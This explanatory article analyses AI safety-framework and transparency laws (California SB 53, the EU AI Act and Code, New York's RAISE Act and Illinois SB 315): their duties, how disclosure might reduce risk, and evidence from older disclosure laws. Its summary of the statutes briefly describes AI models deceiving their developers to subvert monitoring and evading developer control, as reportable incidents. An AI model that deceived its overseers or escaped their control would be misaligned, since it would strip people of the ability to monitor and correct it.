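# How AI transparency and safety-framework laws are meant to reduce risk, and where the reasoning can fail

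## What do the rules require developers to disclose, and to whom?

AI transparency and safety-framework laws require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to publish how they assess and control the systems' dangers, to report on each new model they release, and to tell a public authority about serious incidents. California enacted the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The European Union has similar rules in its AI Act, which is binding, and in a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that will apply from January 2027. None of these measures requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Each company writes its own safety rules, and the law requires it to disclose and follow them.

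### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes frontier models as a handful of very capable models that might do exceptional harm, on the scale of many deaths or a billion dollars in losses. Lawmakers find the category hard to define, because a broad definition burdens fairly benign models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. For now they mostly use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy.

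A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if it is. A typical framework names a few dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. For each one, it describes the tests the developer will run and the safeguards it must have in place once those tests show that a model has the capability. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one. These commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke one risked little beyond its reputation.

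California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with a narrower bill based on transparency. According to another Assembly analysis, legislators then made concessions to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

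The requirements that survived were close to existing practice. In its findings, the legislature calls publishing frameworks an industry best practice and objects only that some developers' reporting is inconsistent and insufficient. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly says that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. The legal change is that the state can now sue a large developer for departing from its own framework.

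### SB 53, duty by duty

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the act, distinguishes two sizes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no civil penalty under the act.

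Nearly every duty depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents, as with ordinary fraud, however large the total.

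**The published framework.** A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a safety framework, and publish it on its website. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, and the company's response to incidents. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that give anyone who copies them the trained model. Another subject is the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer need only describe how it "approaches" each subject. Because the act leaves the content to the company, two developers can both comply with very different levels of caution.

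The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's consent to make the change, and the public may not learn that it has loosened a commitment until the new version is in use.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in the "system card" or "model card", the technical document that companies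 already tend to publish with a model. Under the act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so a model that never leaves the company requires no transparency report, however capable it is.

**Internal deployment.** A large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, through a separate, confidential channel. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

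**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
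- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. On this wording, stealing a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if no one is hurt. The report can be brief. It covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public may also file reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

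**Whistleblowers.** Frontier developers may not stop a "covered employee" from reporting a concern, or punish them for it, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out most of a company's staff, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised a concern every month, and pass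 the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

**Secrecy.** California's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents, does not cover incident reports, internal-use summaries or covered employees' reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information on incidents. Cal OES and the Attorney General may also share individual incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries. A developer may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it and keep the full text for five years.

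**Penalties.** A large frontier developer is liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or breaks its own framework. A statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time is not a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation, and if an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

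### The EU Code and the AI Act

In Europe, the binding duties are in the AI Act, which has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

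Article 55 gives little detail on how to comply, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or EU Code, provides it. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code as a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the Act, with practical measures that providers can adopt to demonstrate compliance. According to CSET, regulators will assume that a provider who adheres to the Code complies with the Act, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty for signatories. Companies that don't sign have the same obligations under the Act and must show that they meet them in some other way.

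Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has signatories report mainly to the regulator. A signatory writes a safety framework, much as developers do in California, and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, within five business days of confirming it. It also prepares a Model Report for each model. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible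 AI, the report goes to the AI Office before the model reaches the market and covers the model's characteristics and how the provider assessed and mitigated systemic risk. The AI Office thus gets a fuller account than anyone gets under SB 53. The public may get less than under SB 53, since signatories need to publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

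The incident rules are also more demanding than California's. Signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of root causes. The rules also cover more kinds of events than California's. For example, signatories must report theft of model weights within five days, even if no one is hurt.

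Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for violating the Act, though not for breaking the Code alone. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### What New York and Illinois add

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two other legislatures have since used it as one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

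New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form on March 27, 2026, and applies from January 1, 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's. They do cover the same subjects, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which may leave less room for generalities than California's "approaches". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, identifies New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

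New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their main owners and contacts, and must share its costs. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements. It must also approve any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer can set a different schedule on its own. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act has no whistleblower section.

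Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, an idea California had dropped. Registration and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028.

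The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy.

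A federal law could override all three state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### Who sees what

The table lists each duty and who receives the disclosure. The public cannot criticize a document that only an authority receives, so the document's effect depends on what that authority does with it. Under the state laws, only large frontier developers face penalties.

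| Duty | Audience | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | | | |
| Safety framework | Public | Continuous; yearly review | $1 million per violation |
| Changed framework, with justification | Public | 30 days after a material change | $1 million |
| Transparency report | Public | At or before deployment | $1 million |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Authority (Cal OES) | Every 3 months, or the developer's own schedule | $1 million |
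| Critical safety incident | Authority (Cal OES; another authority if danger is imminent) | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million |
| **EU Code and AI Act** | | | |
| Safety framework | Authority (AI Office); public summary where necessary | 5 business days after the provider confirms it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Model Report | Authority (AI Office); public summary where necessary | Before the model goes on the market | Same |
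| Serious incident | Authority (AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities) | 2 to 15 days; updates every 4 weeks; final report 60 days after resolution | Same |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | | | |
| Safety framework and transparency report | Public | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Authority (office in the Department of Financial Services) | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | Same |
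| Critical safety incident | Authority (same office; another authority if danger is imminent) | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same |
| Disclosure statement | Authority (same office); public list of filers | Before operating in the state; renewal every 2 years | $1,000 per day |
| **Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028)** | | | |
| Safety framework and transparency report | Public | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
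| Independent audit | Both, in redacted form | Yearly; publication within 30 days of the auditor's report | Same |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Authority (state emergency management agency) | Every 3 months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Authority (same agency and the Attorney General; another authority if danger is imminent) | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same |
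| Disclosure statement | Authority (same agency); public list of filers | Before operating in the state; yearly renewal | $1,000 per day |

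## How is disclosure supposed to make AI safer?

A safety framework published on a company's website can reduce risk only through what people do because of it. A critic may find a gap in it, a prosecutor may sue over a broken promise, or an engineer may run a test that the company would otherwise have skipped. Neither California's legislature nor the drafters of the EU Code set out this reasoning in full, so the five links and five routes below are reconstructed from their texts and from research on older disclosure laws. A link is one step in the reasoning, and a route is a complete path from a mandate to lower risk. The official documents explicitly assert some of the routes and barely mention others.

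### The five links

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if it can. Five things have to go right for this promise to make anyone safer through public criticism.

The link of **accurate disclosure** holds if the developer's statements are true, include what it knows about the danger, and are specific enough that its conduct could contradict them. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions can hardly turn out false, so a reader learns very little from it. Honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Governor Newsom's expert group, points out that developers can disclose only the information they have, and that they cannot fully understand the technology's risks alone. The link has failed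 if a leak, a lawsuit or an outside test reveals a danger that the developer left out, whether it hid the danger or missed it.

**Scrutiny** requires a reader outside the team that wrote the document, such as a journalist, rival, auditor or civil servant, with the skill and access to compare it with a standard or with what the company did. It would be a sign of failure if nobody mentioned a breach for months, even though anyone could have spotted it in the published documents. Another sign would be if two competent reviewers reached opposite conclusions because neither could see the test results behind a summary.

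**Pressure** exists when a bad finding hurts the developer, or a good one benefits it, enough to weigh against the burden of doing better. Fines, lost contracts, resignations and hostile newspaper stories all count. While considering SB 53, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). If delaying a model would cost a company $50 million in sales, a $1 million penalty won't persuade it to wait, though the publicity around a lawsuit might. Pressure can also work in advance if a company expects critics to catch it, so an absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that pressure is missing. Pressure has clearly failed when critics document a breach well and the company faces no consequences.

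**Changed practice** means that the developer tests, secures or releases its models differently because of the mandate. This link fails if the developer changes only the wording of its framework, or if it had already decided on the change for other reasons. The easiest response to criticism over a broken promise is often to withdraw the promise, which SB 53 allows.

The last link is **lower risk**. The new practice has to make serious harm less likely or less severe across all developers, not only the one that changed. This link fails if attackers get around the new safeguards, if the company neglects one danger to test for another, or if dangerous users move to a less careful competitor. Failure here is the hardest to detect because catastrophes are rare, and most people would expect a year to pass without one whether or not the law existed.

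### Two models from older disclosure laws

The same links appear in disclosure laws outside AI. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) examined eight American disclosure systems, including corporate financial reports, nutrition labels and information about workplace hazards. They model disclosure as an "action cycle". A law makes companies produce information. Users notice it, understand it and let it change a decision. The companies then notice that users are deciding differently and change their products or conduct in response. For example, a shopper can compare the salt in two tins of soup and choose one in a few seconds, and the manufacturer can see the result in its sales figures.

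The cycle stops if either side ignores the information. Weil and colleagues argue that the information has to become "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both users and disclosers, and they call this the most important condition for such laws to work. The condition is hard to meet, because even a true and readable disclosure has no effect if it arrives after the user has decided or gives information the user isn't looking for.

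For frontier AI, it is harder to identify who will use the disclosed information. A soup shopper uses disclosure to protect their own heart. A firm that buys a coding assistant has no comparable reason to prefer the developer with better safeguards against biological weapons, because the firm bears a tiny share of that danger whichever product it picks. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that wearing a seat belt greatly reduces the wearer's own risk, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. The likely users of a safety framework are therefore people who act on others' behalf, such as researchers, journalists, officials and insurers, along with some of the developer's own staff and investors. They make fewer decisions than shoppers do, and a company may find those decisions harder to interpret.

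*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, an article on disclosure law, distinguishes helping people choose among existing products (a static aim) from inducing producers to offer better ones (a dynamic aim), and argues that evaluators should judge the two by different criteria. SB 53 and the EU Code have mainly dynamic aims, so a survey showing that ordinary ChatGPT users have never opened a safety framework would be weak evidence against them. The European Accounting Association has made a similar observation about corporate reporting, where some recent rules seem intended to change how firms operate, with better-informed readers as a means to that end.

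The second model relies on shame. In 2002 Ray Pawson, a British specialist in evaluating social programs, compared six "naming and shaming" schemes to work out when they might succeed. In his four-step model, someone identifies the poor performer, someone publishes the name, the public imposes a sanction, and the culprit responds by behaving better. Each step can fail. The identification may be mistaken, the public may not care, and the culprit may dispute the measure, carry on without shame or learn to avoid detection.

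Pawson's model reveals a gap in SB 53 that the action cycle hides. In a typical shaming scheme, an authority grades performers or singles some out before publishing anything. Under SB 53, each developer describes itself in its own terms and no agency has a duty to rank the descriptions, so identifying poor performers is left to whoever chooses to do it. Shaming also depends on people taking the trouble to disapprove and on the company minding, whereas in the action cycle users create pressure through their ordinary choices, which can be entirely selfish.

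### Five routes, and the links each one needs

Both models describe public criticism, but the mandates can also work in four other ways, some of which don't involve the public. The division into these routes and the table's assignment of links to them are again a reconstruction.

| Route | Accurate disclosure | Scrutiny | Pressure | Changed practice | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Needed | By outsiders | Reputation, sales, recruitment | By the developer | Needed |
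| Enforcement of published promises | Needed | By the enforcing authority | Legal penalties | By the developer | Needed |
| Reports that let authorities respond | Needed, and quickly | By the authority | Skipped | By the authority or those it warns | Needed |
| Planning inside the company | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | By the developer | Needed |
| Evidence for later laws | Needed | By legislators and their advisers | Skipped until the new law applies | By whomever the new law binds | Needed |

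**Enforcement of published promises** works like public criticism, except that a paid official replaces the volunteers and a penalty replaces bad press. Its particular weakness is that the developer writes the promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the act for not requiring developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. The act does require large developers to keep to the mitigations they describe, but a company can meet that duty by promising less.

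Reports to authorities work differently, because they can reduce risk without changing the developer's own behavior. Suppose a developer reports that someone has used its model to break into a water company's control system. The authority can warn other water companies that same day, and they can protect themselves even if the developer learns nothing and faces no penalty. This doesn't depend on pressure on the developer, but the authority must have the staff to understand the report and the power to act on it.

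**Planning** is the most direct route. A company that has to write a framework must decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, who will watch for them, and what will happen if they appear. It has to decide this before a finished model and a launch date give everyone a reason to prefer one answer. In principle, planning could change practice even if the company never published the plan. But it works only if the people who write the plan can bind those who build the models, and only if the company would not have planned anyway. That last condition conflicts slightly with an argument made for disclosure laws. Bommasani and colleagues say the laws will cost companies little because developers already produce much of the information for internal use. To that extent, the duty to publish forces no new thinking. Planning should therefore matter most for companies that had no serious framework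 before the law, and for subjects that earlier frameworks left out.

The route through later laws is the slowest, since it reduces no risk until a legislature acts and the new law works. It is also unusually robust. Frameworks full of generalities give public critics little to go on, but a legislator can cite the generalities as a reason to set standards. In November 2026, for example, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards, though vague frameworks may not have prompted them.

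These routes rely on the same documents, and they can interfere with each other. A developer will probably report an embarrassing incident more fully if the report stays confidential, but then the public can't read it. It will also write more candidly if no one can use its words in court. The EU Code's recital on serious incidents evidently responds to this problem by having signatories recognize that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Whoever designs a mandate has to choose which route to favor, because strengthening one may weaken another.

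### What lawmakers and their advisers claim

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, gives the fullest official statement of the reasoning. It doesn't argue for or against any particular bill. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose useless rules, while those that wait may be too late to prevent harm. The report proposes to ease the dilemma with policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. Its slogan is "trust but verify", meaning that developers, who know their models best, should explain what they do about the risks, and others should be able to check.

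The report explicitly describes four of the five routes. Clear information about developers' safety practices helps a government decide whether it needs further rules and which companies to target with limited enforcement resources. Incident reports let agencies discover harms that nobody thought to list in advance and warn users about them. On public criticism, the report notes that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice problems with a technology, and concludes that disclosures should often be public. Planning is less prominent, but the report does argue that early risk assessment helps a company build safety into its designs.

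The report's boldest claim is that disclosure can turn competition between developers into a "race to the top". If everyone can see each company's safety measures, a company that falls short will stand out and attract scrutiny. The report says the measures must also be verified, a condition that summaries of the argument tend to omit. Without verification, competition could instead weaken safety measures. A developer that admits to a worrying test result looks worse than one that ran a weaker test and found nothing, and readers who can't tell the difference will favor the developer that ran the weaker test.

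The historical cases in the report are better evidence for verification than for disclosure. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. These cases show that a company may hide a danger it understands, but not that a duty to publish would have solved the problem. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer were public in the early 1950s, yet the first American regulation of cigarettes, a one-line warning on the packet, came only in 1966. The report itself concludes that transparency alone is insufficient. Its success stories are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, and in all three the government regulated the product directly.

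They also respond to the charge of "transparency washing", the worry that governments will pursue disclosure as a substitute for action. They argue that public disclosure gives the press, researchers and civil society information they can use, and that a government can commit itself to a concrete plan for analyzing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. The second argument is stronger, but SB 53 only partly provides for such a plan. Under the act, Cal OES reviews developers' incident reports, and the state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. The act has no similar arrangement for reviewing the frameworks.

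SB 53 opens with legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA, that repeat several of the report's claims more briefly. Legislators find that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, which summarizes the case for public criticism. They are more definite about incident reports, which are meant to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. They also want the law to alert policymakers to serious risks, and they expect that further legislation may be necessary if smaller companies' models become dangerous. Penalties for broken promises appear in the operative clauses but not in the findings. The legislature ends the findings modestly, stating that it intends to create more transparency but that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

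According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, incident reporting is meant to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. But most of the act's incident categories require that harm has already occurred. The committee's analysis lists a narrowing of this kind among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Reports in those categories can still prevent a second incident.

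European officials justify disclosure mainly as an aid to planning and supervision. The ten recitals in the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues cover assessing risk throughout a model's life, cooperating with the AI Office, and keeping records as events unfold, and none mentions public criticism. Records must be kept at the time because the information that explains a serious incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone looks. Under the measures that follow, a signatory must define and justify tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the signatory must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed that framework, and record any departures and the reasons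 for them.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treats the risk tiers as a form of precommitment, because a company must decide in advance which capabilities it would find unacceptable instead of using its discretion near the release date. It also credits the Code's public summaries with enabling outside scrutiny, but the Code requires them only in some cases. The Code supports enforcement more firmly than public scrutiny, since one stated objective of the chapter is to let the AI Office assess whether providers comply with the AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code. That article says incident reporting is meant to inform the control of systemic risk and reduce companies' information advantage.

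A year after SB 53 passed, the emphasis in California had shifted toward later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the act, presents it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policies. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. Brookings had also described the act as a first step that uses structured transparency to build evidence for future regulation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California should not stop at SB 53, and that it still needs stronger means of evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Several of them also worked on the California Report, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of using disclosure to inform future policy.

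If SB 53 is mainly meant to inform later laws, then critics who complain that it sets no safety standard are judging it by the wrong test. But the law can then succeed only if it produces evidence faster than the technology changes and someone uses that evidence.

### How the odds combine

People tend to overrate arguments with many steps, because each step sounds likely by itself. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that accurate disclosure, scrutiny, pressure and changed practice each have a probability of 0.8, and that each figure already assumes the earlier steps have held. The probability that all four hold is

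0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

So a mandate that depends on four fairly reliable links changes what a developer does less than half the time. If that change then has a 0.8 chance of lowering risk, the overall chance that the mandate lowers risk is 0.33.

A second route helps. If it also has four links at 0.8, and the two routes succeed or fail independently, then both fail with probability 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.65. But two routes that start from the same published framework are not independent. If the framework is false, the journalist and the prosecutor both go wrong. When the routes share their first link, the calculation is

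0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8³)²) = 0.61.

The loss is small here because the shared link, accurate disclosure, is fairly likely to hold. If its probability were only 0.3, the combined probability of success for the two routes could not exceed 0.3, however well everyone else did their work. This limit is a reason to support whistleblower protection and independent tests, which can reveal the truth when a document is false, and planning, which can help even if the document informs no one.

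Links can also hold or fail together within a company. If half of all developers are cooperative, with every link at 0.95, and half are evasive, with every link at 0.65, the average link is still 0.8. But the chance that one route changes practice, averaged across the two groups, is 0.50 instead of 0.41, because good links tend to occur together. A second route of the same kind raises the chance to 0.65, a gain of 0.15, compared with 0.24 if the links were independent. Extra routes add less when the same companies defeat all of them. If the evasive companies also run the greatest risks, the average overstates how much danger the law removes.

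A link can also work only partly. A developer may report candidly on cyberattacks but vaguely on biological weapons. A regulator may read the summary and skip the appendix. A safeguard may stop novices but barely slow an expert. It would be more realistic to ask how much of the possible benefit remains after each step. Some steps could make matters worse, as when fear of lawsuits leads a developer to publish less than it did voluntarily. The 0.41 is therefore not an estimate of what SB 53 achieves, but the example shows where an improvement would matter. Raising a link from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the route's chance of working by 1.125, while raising one from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles it.

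### Judging a link without a control group

Researchers usually test whether a policy works by comparing the people or firms it covers with similar ones it doesn't. This is hard to do for AI laws because there are only a handful of leading developers, SB 53 began to apply to all of them in the same month, and most had already published frameworks. Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code, with the companies that signed would not be a fair test, because Meta chose to refuse and the AI Act binds it anyway. Comparing the years before and after the law is also difficult because the technology changes so quickly that the models of 2026 have dangers that those of 2024 did not.

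A chapter on evaluation published by Australia's Productivity Commission distinguishes three kinds of policy. Simple policies consist of one predictable process, complicated policies have several parts that work differently in different places, and complex policies change as people respond to them. Safety-framework laws are complicated because they are meant to reduce risk in several ways, and complex because developers rewrite their frameworks in response. Evaluators of such policies often examine each part of the causal explanation separately.

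Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2001, is one way to assess whether a policy helped produce a result. The evaluator writes down each step by which the policy should produce the result, the assumptions behind each step, and the other things that might explain the same result. They gather the available evidence, see which steps it supports, look for more evidence where the explanation is weakest, and revise it. If the expected steps occurred and the other explanations don't account for the result by themselves, the evaluator concludes that the policy probably contributed to the result, which is a deliberately weaker claim than saying the policy caused it.

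Process tracing examines a single case in more depth. Suppose a developer begins to have outside experts test each model before release, and someone credits SB 53. The change might instead be due to a demanding customer, a competitor's example or a frightening accident. The researcher looks for evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than under the others. If the company made its decision before anyone there had heard of the bill, the claim is wrong. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which a true claim must pass, though passing proves little. Minutes of a meeting in which executives cite the act as their reason would be a "smoking gun". Finding such evidence strongly supports the claim, and not finding it weakens the claim only modestly.

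The difference is a matter of probability. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the act did or didn't cause the change. They judge that such minutes would come to light 30 percent of the time if it did, and 3 percent of the time if it didn't. Finding them raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.91.

Failing to find them lowers it only from 0.50 to 0.42.

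Both methods suit the middle of the chain, where people write emails, hold meetings and give reasons, but they have serious limits. Companies own most of the relevant records and can choose which to release, and executives may credit the law or deny its influence for their own reasons. Investigators can rule out only the explanations they have thought of. A well-traced case shows that a link held once, for one company, but not how often it holds or how large the effect was.

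Neither method can show whether a law prevented a catastrophe. Even if a law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82 percent to 90 percent. An evaluator could therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the law had worked. Evidence on the last link has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

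## Have disclosure laws worked in other industries?

Disclosure laws have changed how companies behave in several industries, sometimes by a third or more. The larger effects came from workers, officials and investors who could act on bad news, and probably from organizations that learned from having to measure themselves. Little of the change came from customers who read the disclosures and took their money elsewhere. Most of the good evidence concerns things that are easy to count, such as bacteria in tap water or missing guardrails in a factory. A smaller group of laws makes companies write their own safety plans, as SB 53 does, and researchers know less about how well these laws work.

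### Customers are a weak source of pressure

The most famous success is Los Angeles County's rule that restaurants display a card in the window with the grade from their latest health inspection. The county voted for the rule a month after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens in November 1997. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so only the display was new. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so the study could compare restaurants under different rules in the same months.

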